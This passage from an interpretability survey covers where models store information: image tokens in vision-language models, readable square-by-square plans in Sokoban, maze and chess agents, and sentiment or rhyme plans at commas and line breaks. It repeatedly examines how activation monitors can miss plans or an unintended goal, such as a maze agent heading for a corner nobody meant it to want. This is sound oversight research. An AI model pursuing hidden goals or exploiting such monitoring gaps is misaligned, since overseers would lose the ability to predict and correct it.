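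*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found mixed effects. With an anchor taken from a DINO model, a mid-sized network became much better at matching the same content across different views, but the patches' appearance did not become consistently easier to decode. In a larger network, appearance became easier to decode in deep layers, but matching did not consistently improve. Good similarity maps do not ensure that probes will work, so an overseer who plans to use probes has to test them directly.

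### Where vision-language models keep an object

Vision-language models pass the tokens from a vision transformer through a small adapter into a language model, which processes them alongside the words of a question. Because of the outliers, the answer to "Is there a dog?" might come from a few summary tokens in the background instead of the tokens that cover the dog.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) tested this by ablation. They used images in which LLaVA-1.5 recognised a small object, but not once noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens with an average token just before the tokens entered the language model. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong after this replacement when the model had to describe the image, answer a yes-or-no question, or answer an open question.

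| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| High-norm | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Highest attribution scores | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Information about the object is mostly near the object, and the high-norm tokens hardly matter for this task. But much of that information lies just outside the object's outline. Neo and colleagues get their headline drop of over 70% only when they also remove the adjacent tokens.

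Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, ran similar tests on LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-3.5, and also asked the models to draw boxes around objects. When they replaced the object's tokens, InternVL-3.5's score for boxes fell from 72.6% to 11.3%, and its score for recognizing objects fell from 83.3% to 33.2%. Replacing the high-norm tokens left both scores essentially unchanged. The model could have recognized the remaining 33.2% from the surrounding scene, since a plate suggests a fork, or from information that had spread to more distant tokens.

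The language model appears to use the object's tokens as a marked-out region. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied random tokens from the object into a ring around it, the predicted box grew to match. They argue that the arrangement of tokens inside the region matters little. That holds for LLaVA-1.5, whose smaller version scored 35.3% both before and after they shuffled the object's tokens, but the same shuffle cut InternVL-3.5's score from 72.6% to 37.7%.

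Shuffling all the image tokens in InternVL-3.5 barely affected recognition, which stayed at 81.2%, but reduced the score for bounding boxes to 4.7%. The model can therefore name an object without being able to locate it.

Answers about relations between objects are harder to trace to particular tokens. In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, in front of or behind another. Replacing the first object's tokens cut the model's score for locating it from 84.5% to 19.6%, but accuracy on the relation fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%. Replacing a ring of surrounding tokens as well lowered accuracy on the relation to 89.7%.

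Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout of the scene but not the exact outline of each object. The replaced tokens may instead leave a recognisable gap that still shows where the object was. Consistent with this, relation accuracy fell more when the team stopped the text tokens from attending to those positions at all. Either way, a heatmap that highlights only the object would miss part of the basis for the answer.

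### Reading image tokens in words

If an object's tokens hold most of the information about it, an overseer might hope to read them directly. The usual tool is the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as though it came from the last one. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the calculation for the token of patch i at layer l as

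$$p=\text{softmax}\big(U\,h_l(s_i)\big)$$

where h is the token's activation and U is the matrix that the language model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word fragment it knows. The highest-scoring fragments serve as a description of the patch.

Neo and colleagues found that the top fragment named the right object at 23.7% of the positions covering it, even in the best layer for each image. In Qwen2-VL the figure was 6.5%. Some readings were more specific than an object's name, such as "diam" on a sweater with a diamond pattern. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the tokens covering a plate gave nothing useful in early layers, but gave "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onwards.

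A poor reading of a token can result from a flaw in the decoding tool. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that image tokens in late layers often decode to commas and words such as "a" and "in". After removing a component that these tokens share with text, the same positions decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed list of word fragments with words in context. They ran about 3 million image captions through the language model and stored the words' activations at several layers. To describe an image token, they looked up the stored activations closest to it. One patch of a building, for example, matched the word "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower.

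GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest words fitted the image, and its judgements agreed substantially with people's. Averaged over 15 models, it accepted 68% of tokens with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. A third method, which compares image tokens with the vectors for words at the model's input, reached 32%. Results varied widely among previously released models. LatentLens reached 86% on Molmo-7B but only 33% to 35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

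The 68% does not measure how local the tokens are, because GPT-5 could also accept a word that described something elsewhere in the image. An outlier in the sky that decodes to "aircraft" would count as a success. Krojer and colleagues also did not test whether these descriptions affect a model's answers. Neo and colleagues came across a case where they apparently had no effect. Using the logit lens on a picture of apples, they found numbers on background tokens, possibly a count of the apples. When they replaced those tokens, the model's description of the picture did not change and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model had probably added them itself.

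## Game-playing agents whose plans can be read square by square

The image tokens of a vision-language model represent what is in a picture. In some game-playing agents, the activations at a square also represent what the agent will do there later. An overseer who could read such a plan could step in before a harmful action.

### A Sokoban agent with its plan laid out on the board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and playing well requires thinking many moves ahead. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays on an 8×8 board with four boxes. The agent learned by trial and error, and its designers gave it no simulator of the game or search procedure.

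The agent is a convolutional network with a memory. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them with 3×3 convolutions, so the memory has the same layout as the board. The agent runs all three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. The architecture doesn't force the numbers at a square to describe that square. At every tick, each layer also takes the mean and maximum of its previous output over the whole board and feeds a transformed version back to every square, so a box in one corner can affect the activations in the opposite corner almost at once. If the numbers at a square do describe that square, the agent must have learned this in training.

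Bush and colleagues looked for two pieces of information at each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square again, and if so from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so in which direction

Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the game ended. A probe that predicts them during the game is reading a forecast of the agent's own behaviour.

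To test for locality, they trained one set of linear probes on the 32 numbers at a single square and another on the 288 numbers in the surrounding 3×3 block. If the agent spread its plan for a square over the neighbouring squares, the larger probes should do much better. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could get high accuracy by always guessing it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of a probe's predictions of a value that are right) and recall R (the share of that value's true cases that it finds):

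$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are their third-layer scores, averaged over the five values. The probes in the bottom row received the board instead of the agent's activations.

| Input to the probe | Agent's steps, 1×1 | Agent's steps, 3×3 | Box pushes, 1×1 | Box pushes, 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-layer activations | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The board | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Including the neighbouring squares in the probe's input raises its score by 0.04 to 0.07 when the input is the agent's activations, but by 0.24 to 0.27 when it is the board. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent stores its plan for a square at that square. This is broadly right, although for box pushes, including the neighbours still closes about half of the gap to a perfect score. The second layer is more local for box pushes, since its single-square probes already score 0.93 and including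 the neighbours adds only 0.01.

The decoded values, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes change as the agent computes. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor, which would have sealed the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, a longer route had replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game, the decoded plan became more accurate over the extra ticks. An overseer who reads the plan too early may therefore see one that the agent will go on to revise.

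The map also shows where things will happen but not when. Bush and colleagues trained probes on an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps later, but these probes did only modestly better than probes given the board. If two planned paths cross, the arrows don't show which one the agent will take first.

### Writing a new plan into chosen squares

To test whether the agent uses the plan that the probes read, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has a vector w_k of 32 weights for each value k, such as "up" or "never". Adding that vector to the activations g at square (x, y) should make the agent treat the square as having that value:

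$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and one direction at the start of the long route, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

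| Layer edited | Agent redirected | With random vectors | Box redirected | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The box result in the third layer is the clearest evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there. For the agent's own path, the random results in the third layer had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have worked fairly often. Disturbing the short path may be enough to send the agent down the long one. Consistent with this, edits to the agent's path became much less successful when the researchers left out the "never" vectors.

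Editing the agent's plan could also improve its play. In another 200 levels, a box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and pushing it onto that target blocked the way to the last box. The agent failed all of these levels unless it had extra time to compute. Adding a step into the corridor to its plan, or a push that moved the box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra time.

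### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another agent with the same architecture and found that they could read its plan from individual channels, without adding probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups.

| What the channels show | Number |
|---|---|
| Squares where a box will move in one direction | 20 |
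| Squares where the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Planned moves in several directions | 29 |
| Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| The next action, marked at the agent's square | 4 |
| The next action, marked at every square | 4 |
| Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the 59 channels in the first three rows path channels. Since each one has a known meaning, the convolution weights that connect them show how the network builds a plan:

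1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short stretches of path next to them.
2. Other weights extend each stretch by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker weights pass the path to a channel for another direction, which produces a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activations, which stop the path.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

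The same weights let the network abandon a path that hits a wall. In one large level, a path growing backwards from the target passed a junction and ran into a wall. The negative activation at the wall then spread back along the path to the junction and weakened that route. A different route grew from the junction and met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the wall to be positive, the network drew a path straight through it. In tests on cases from 512 levels, this intervention stopped the network from erasing the path in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold long-range plans and in 48.9% for channels that hold the next few moves.

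This account also explains why the agent, which trained on small boards, fails on some much larger ones, because activation fades along long paths. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2. The agent had failed a zigzag level on boards larger than 15×15, but with this change it solved the level on boards up to 25×25. Suppose, for illustration, that each extension passed on 80% of the activation, so that only 11% remained after ten squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise the 80% to 96%, and 66% would then remain after ten squares.

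The researchers used the same knowledge to audit the agent's preferences. It apparently favours whichever route connects first, rather than the shortest, even though training penalised every step. The researchers wrote two unfinished routes into its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion, and the agent chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the agent chose the shorter one. Because routes grow one square at a time, the first to connect is usually the shortest, so watching the agent play ordinary levels would probably not have distinguished this from a preference for short routes.

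Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and weights. The researchers labelled these networks with an automatic method that only partly matched their manual labels on the original network.

### What the channel labels leave out

Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, then letting the network recompute those channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Group size explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

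Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 21 unlabelled channels, which are among the other 37, as not very useful. The ablation is weak evidence for that, because it removes only a channel's memory. The eight next-action channels are also among the 37, yet editing them changed the agent's action to a chosen alternative about 99% of the time, so a channel can be crucial even if erasing its memory does little harm. More than a fifth of the channels remain unexplained, even though the network is small and the researchers inspected it one channel at a time. They also can't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes its plan.

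Editing the labelled channels changed the agent's behaviour more reliably than edits based on probes. Editing the box channels produced a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the channels that track the agent's own path, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

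Reading the channels by location also requires correcting for an offset. Many channels are shifted a square or two from the part of the board they describe, much like the convolution in the first section that copies each position's left neighbour. Taufeeque and colleagues worked out each channel's shift and undid it before drawing their maps, because otherwise a map would show a planned push on the wrong square.

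The network spreads its final decision across the whole board, so this step isn't local. Four channels mark the next action at the agent's square. The network then takes each channel's maximum over the board and copies it to every square in four other channels, which the output layers use. A probe on any empty corner could then reveal that the agent is about to move left. Someone who wants to know which part of the board led to the move has to look at the activations from before this copying.

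### A maze agent with two goals

An agent can also keep a readable record of a goal that it doesn't always pursue. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

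About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that are active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced these channels' activations with ones from another maze. At the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner, this changed the agent's most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels mainly encode the cheese's position, but also something else.

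Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, the researchers took the probability p_i of each correct step on the direct path to a square and calculated the geometric mean over the n steps:

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

This path probability averaged 0.647 over all squares in 13×13 mazes when they edited one channel, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per step, so the chance of following a whole path is lower. An agent that takes each of ten steps with probability 0.695 follows the entire path only 2.6% of the time, although it may still arrive by a detour.

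Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they didn't find. The edits also raised a single activation, which doesn't match the pattern that real cheese produces, and this could explain part of the gap. Either way, an auditor who disabled these 11 channels couldn't assume that the agent had stopped looking for cheese.

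The channels also don't show which goal the agent will pursue, and can mark the cheese correctly while the agent walks away from it. A simple statistical model based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the top right corner, predicted the agent's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The researchers did not find matching channels for the goal of reaching the corner, the goal an auditor would most want to find because nobody intended the agent to have it.

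### Future moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest, provides a harder test of whether plans stay in place, because its network is a transformer. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. The full engine combines this network with a search through possible games, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass.

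In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the chess network Leela would store information about the rook move on h4, the square where the rook lands. They tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller version of it did not.

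For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, then patched in activations from the changed board, one square at a time. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move. In layer 10, patching the follow-up move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

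One attention head in layer 12 then often carries this information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's landing square. Setting the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million weights like it in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

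These puzzles are not typical positions. The selection favoured sacrifices, and in 83% of the puzzles the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted such puzzles by type and found that the head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. When the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head mattered much more than the others. An overseer who learned to read plans from one kind of position could therefore miss them in another.

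Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead, up to the seventh (counting both players' moves), though probes became less accurate with distance. In positions with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares of one line often led the network to play the other, so it seems to evaluate more than one line. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect. The network may use that information less directly, or not at all.

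### When the network computes a plan and plays something else

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more serious limit on predicting behaviour from a readable plan. They adapted the logit lens to Leela to see which move the network would choose after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move was the top choice in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with another. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection rules, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

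The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the landing square of the follow-up move had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the network did not play the winning move. In 68.3% of cases it chose a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. Most of the winning moves it passed over led to a sacrifice.

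Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play, because the later layers put more weight on protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to those threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had solved before. The preference therefore helps in some positions and hurts in others.

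The training objective doesn't seem to explain the errors. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move an average weight of 93.1%. The network probably learned a habit that works in ordinary games and applied it to these puzzles, where it fails.

A network therefore may not act on the plan an overseer decodes from it. A monitor that read only the middle layers would predict the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final feed-forward network demoted it. In another system, such a monitor might find a safe plan that the last layers discard. Any monitor that reads plans from the middle layers also needs to check what the later layers do to them.

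### How much depends on the board

Local plans don't require the Sokoban agent's particular architecture. Bush and colleagues also trained an agent based on a ResNet, with 24 blocks of convolutions, no memory and no pooling. Single-square probes could read its plan too. They were most accurate for box pushes around layer 10 and for the agent's own steps around layer 16, so the network may have worked out the box routes before its own path. Edits to the plan worked very well in the first layer, even though probes were more accurate in later ones, so the best layer for changing a plan may be different from the best one for reading it.

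The ResNet still keeps an 8×8 grid through all its blocks, and Leela has one token per square. In each case, the researchers studied a game played on a grid, using a network with the same layout. In Sokoban, what happens on a square also depends mainly on its neighbours, and Bush and colleagues took this into account when choosing what to look for.

An agent's plan can be hard to read even when its world is a grid. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on Mini PacMan, in which it eats food in a 13×13 maze while ghosts chase it. Probes for the direction of the agent's next step onto each square had worked in Sokoban but found little here. After some experimenting, the researchers found that they could tell from a single square's activations whether the agent would visit that square within the next 16 steps. Probes for the direction of those visits did much better when given a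 3×3 block of squares instead of one. The agent may spread the direction over neighbouring squares, or it may store only the visits, in which case the larger probes work out the direction from the shape of the path. Bush and colleagues suspect that neither the visits nor their directions are exactly the concepts the agent uses to plan.

They don't expect local plans in agents that control simulated robot bodies with fully connected networks, whose activations have no spatial layout. A researcher would have to probe a whole layer. Software agents that write code or handle email also lack a board. Language models can plan ahead, but text has no token set aside for each future action, so an overseer would first have to locate the plan.

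These games also provide little evidence about how locality affects performance. Agents like the one Bush and colleagues studied rival MuZero, a system with built-in search, at Sokoban, so an agent can have a readable plan and still play well. But this locality arose in ordinary training, on tasks that suit it. Imposing it on a network that would otherwise spread its plan out could still reduce performance.

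## Language models that store a sentence's meaning on its commas and names

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that small language models store information about other words at punctuation marks and names, which are easy to find in a text. For example, the activations at a comma often record whether the clause before it was favourable, and the model uses that record when it answers.

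### A direction for sentiment

Tigges and colleagues first looked for a direction in the activations that separates positive words from negative ones. A direction is a list of weights that turns an activation into a score, as a linear probe does. The researchers wrote short film reviews from a template, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and collected the activations at the adjectives. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average for negative reviews from the average for positive ones:

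$$d=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}a_x-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}a_x$$

Here a_x is the activation at the adjective in review x, and P and N are the sets of positive and negative reviews. Clustering and principal component analysis find the main split in the activations without using the labels. Logistic regression fits a linear probe. Distributed alignment search adjusts the direction until swapping activations along it changes the model's answer as much as possible.

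In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, all five methods found similar directions. Their cosine similarities, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The score also changes with context. In "You never fail", the score at "fail" starts negative and turns positive after a few layers.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether models use this direction by swapping only the part of the activations that lies along it between paired phrases from real film reviews. In Pythia-1.4B, an open research model, swapping along the direction from distributed alignment search reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of pairs, compared with 14.8% for the clustering direction and 0.6% for random directions. Distributed alignment search might be expected to do best because it trains for this effect, but it had trained only on the template reviews.

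### From the adjective to the final word

The template ends with "Conclusion: This movie is", and the model has to supply a word such as "great" or "terrible". In GPT-2 small, the last token attends directly to "horrible" and "hated", but the model also passes their sentiment through the second "movie". Tigges and colleagues traced the process to nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to "movie", and others copy it from all three words to the last token.

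In this short template, the route through "movie" has a modest effect. Disrupting what the two main heads wrote at "movie" changed the logit difference (the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one) by 7% and 4%.

A harder task made the model rely more on such summaries. In one story, Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, both are invited to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". To choose correctly between "excited" and "nervous", the model must track which person loves parties. In Pythia-2.8B, heads at the second "Jack" and at "feels" attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". Heads at the last token then attended to "Jack" and "feels". The information therefore travelled from the phrase to the comma, then to the name and "feels", and then to the end of the text.

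Tigges and colleagues patched in activations from a story with the two preferences reversed. They froze the attention weights so that the model could not shift its attention to other tokens. Patching the phrases and their commas reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas reduced it by 37%, so the two commas mattered about as much as the phrases they summarised.

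### What the commas contribute in real reviews

The researchers then gave Pythia-2.8B real one-sentence reviews to label as positive or negative. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the sentiment direction from the activations.

| Direction removed at | Accuracy | Above-chance accuracy lost | Fall in logit difference |
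|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 62% | 76% | 71% |
| Commas only | 82% | 36% | 18% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the fall from 100% to 62% loses 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%, and the fall to 82% loses 18, or 36%. Removing random directions from every token changed accuracy and the logit difference by less than 1%.

Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy passes through the commas. The share is about a quarter when measured by logit difference. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips, and a small shift in the logits can flip the answer on reviews that were already close. They also didn't run a control that removed the direction from an equal number of other tokens, which would show how much more commas matter than ordinary words.

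The model may rely on these summaries more when the original words are further back. The researchers returned to the party stories, ended each preference phrase with a period and added irrelevant text after it, such as a description of someone's hat. They then calculated

$$R=\frac{\text{change in logit difference from patching the periods}}{\text{change in logit difference from patching the phrases before them}}$$

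| Irrelevant tokens added | R |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no added text, patching the periods had 29% of the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 added tokens, it had 15% more effect than patching the phrases. The ratio of the two effects would rise whether the periods mattered more or the phrases mattered less. Twenty-two tokens is only a sentence or two, so the trend might not continue through a long document.

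### Two correct maps of one sentence

In an invented example, a model labels the review "The film was dreadful, as expected" as positive or negative. The word "dreadful" starts with a sentiment value of −1, and every other token starts with 0. By a middle layer, the comma has copied the −1. The last token then adds the value at "dreadful" to three times the value at the comma, for a score of −1 + 3 × (−1) = −4. In this example, a dash in place of the comma would also copy the −1.

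| Change | New score | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "dreadful" with a neutral word in the input | 0 | 4 |
| Replace the comma with a dash in the input | −4 | 0 |
| Set "dreadful" to 0 at the middle layer | −3 | 1 |
| Set the comma to 0 at the middle layer | −1 | 3 |

A heatmap over the input would highlight only "dreadful", while one over the middle layer would make the comma three times as bright as "dreadful". Both are correct, because the input map shows which word caused the negative score and the middle-layer map shows where the model stores the evidence at that layer.

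Explaining why a review got its label requires the input map, and monitoring or editing the model's activations requires the middle-layer map. An auditor who confuses the two might wrongly conclude that the model judges films by their punctuation, or that the word "dreadful" hardly matters because changing the activation at that word has little effect.

The important position can also change abruptly from one layer to the next. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how a Llama model answers questions that involve adding a number to a weekday. Patching the activations at the named day stopped working after layer 17, and the answer appeared at the last token around layer 18. A heatmap of activations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer it shows.

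### Punctuation as memory in other models

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) looked for stored context of any kind. They trained a copy of the model to reconstruct all the preceding text from the activations at a single token. The reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners such as "the", and worst from nouns. This held for every model they examined from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

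They also deleted punctuation from the input of four models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which hides facts in long texts. One would expect the larger loss on long texts if punctuation serves as memory. But deleting commas also makes text harder to parse and less like the text the models trained on, so the test is weak evidence about what the commas store.

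In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" Without changing the text, they zeroed either the activations at the periods and question mark or the activations at all other tokens, one layer at a time. In GPT-2 small, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good accuracy in five of 12 layers. The same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in a Gemma model.

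Even the GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which was necessary and sufficient on its own in the last five layers. The question mark is at the end of the prompt, where the model presumably produces its answer, so the late layers would depend on any symbol in that position.

The periods provide better evidence of a summary. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first period with one from another prompt, then asked about a fact that appeared only in that other prompt. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the other prompt about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. Around the same layer, replacing the activations in the sentence itself lost much of its effect. GPT-2 showed a similar pattern, but changes at the period barely affected the Gemma model. An overseer who finds a summary at one model's punctuation therefore can't assume that another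 model stores one there.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

A model can also use punctuation and line breaks to prepare text it has not yet written. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku often chose a rhyme before starting the line that would contain it. In one example, which Maar, Paperno and colleagues recount in *What's the Plan?* (2026), the model received a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Its activations at the line break already represented "rabbit". Suppressing that representation made the model end the line with words such as "habit" much more often and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

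When the Anthropic team inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the "grab it" couplet, such edits worked only at the line break. But the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because the model is closed.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They subtracted the average activation for lines with one rhyme from the average for lines with another, then added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

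In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished the information a position contains from the information the model uses. In the largest models of three families, linear probes could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at one position, in all layers at once, with those from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. The table shows how often the model switched to that rhyme.

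| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around layer 30, the last word lost most of its influence on the rhyme, and the line break became the main influence. In the other models, the rhyme continued to depend on the last word throughout writing, even where a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Monitoring the line break might predict these models' rhymes well, but editing the activations there would have almost no effect on the rhymes. These results come from only five pairs of prompts, although Ma and Rui found the same pattern with a second method and more data.

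### Whether a position still identifies its token

If tokens hold so much information about other tokens, the word at a given position may be a poor label for the activations there. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested this on BERT, an early language model that reads text in both directions. They trained a linear map to recover each token's original input vector from its activation, then picked the token in the same passage whose input vector was closest to the result. Even in the last layer, this identified 93% of tokens correctly.

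A token can be identifiable from its activation even when the activation mostly reflects other tokens. Brunner and colleagues also measured how strongly each activation responded to small changes in each input token, then calculated the share due to the token at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token had more influence than the original one. A diagram of attention in late layers may therefore appear to link two words when it links two mixtures of many words.

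Most current language models are also trained to predict the next token in each column, which favors replacing the current one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) used the logit lens to find at what depth this happens. In Gemma-2-2B, activations mostly decoded to their own token in early layers and to the next token in late ones, and the change came around layer 17 of 26. The depth varied by token. In one passage, the column for "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20, while the column for "into" had stopped decoding to "into" by layer 7. Llama and Mistral models showed a similar change at other depths.

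A model's training task affects how many layers a token stays recognisable for. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) compared models trained to predict the next word, to translate, and to fill in hidden words. In the first two, the representations of "is", "are", "was" and "were" became increasingly mixed in later layers, but they stayed distinct in the model that filled in hidden words.

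Information about the separate tokens in names and long words fades much earlier. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) trained probes to recover the current and preceding tokens from activations in two Llama models. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. The model may be replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found direct evidence of this for single words split into several tokens. The last token could be matched to the whole word more than 80% of the time at layer 15, but less reliably in later layers.

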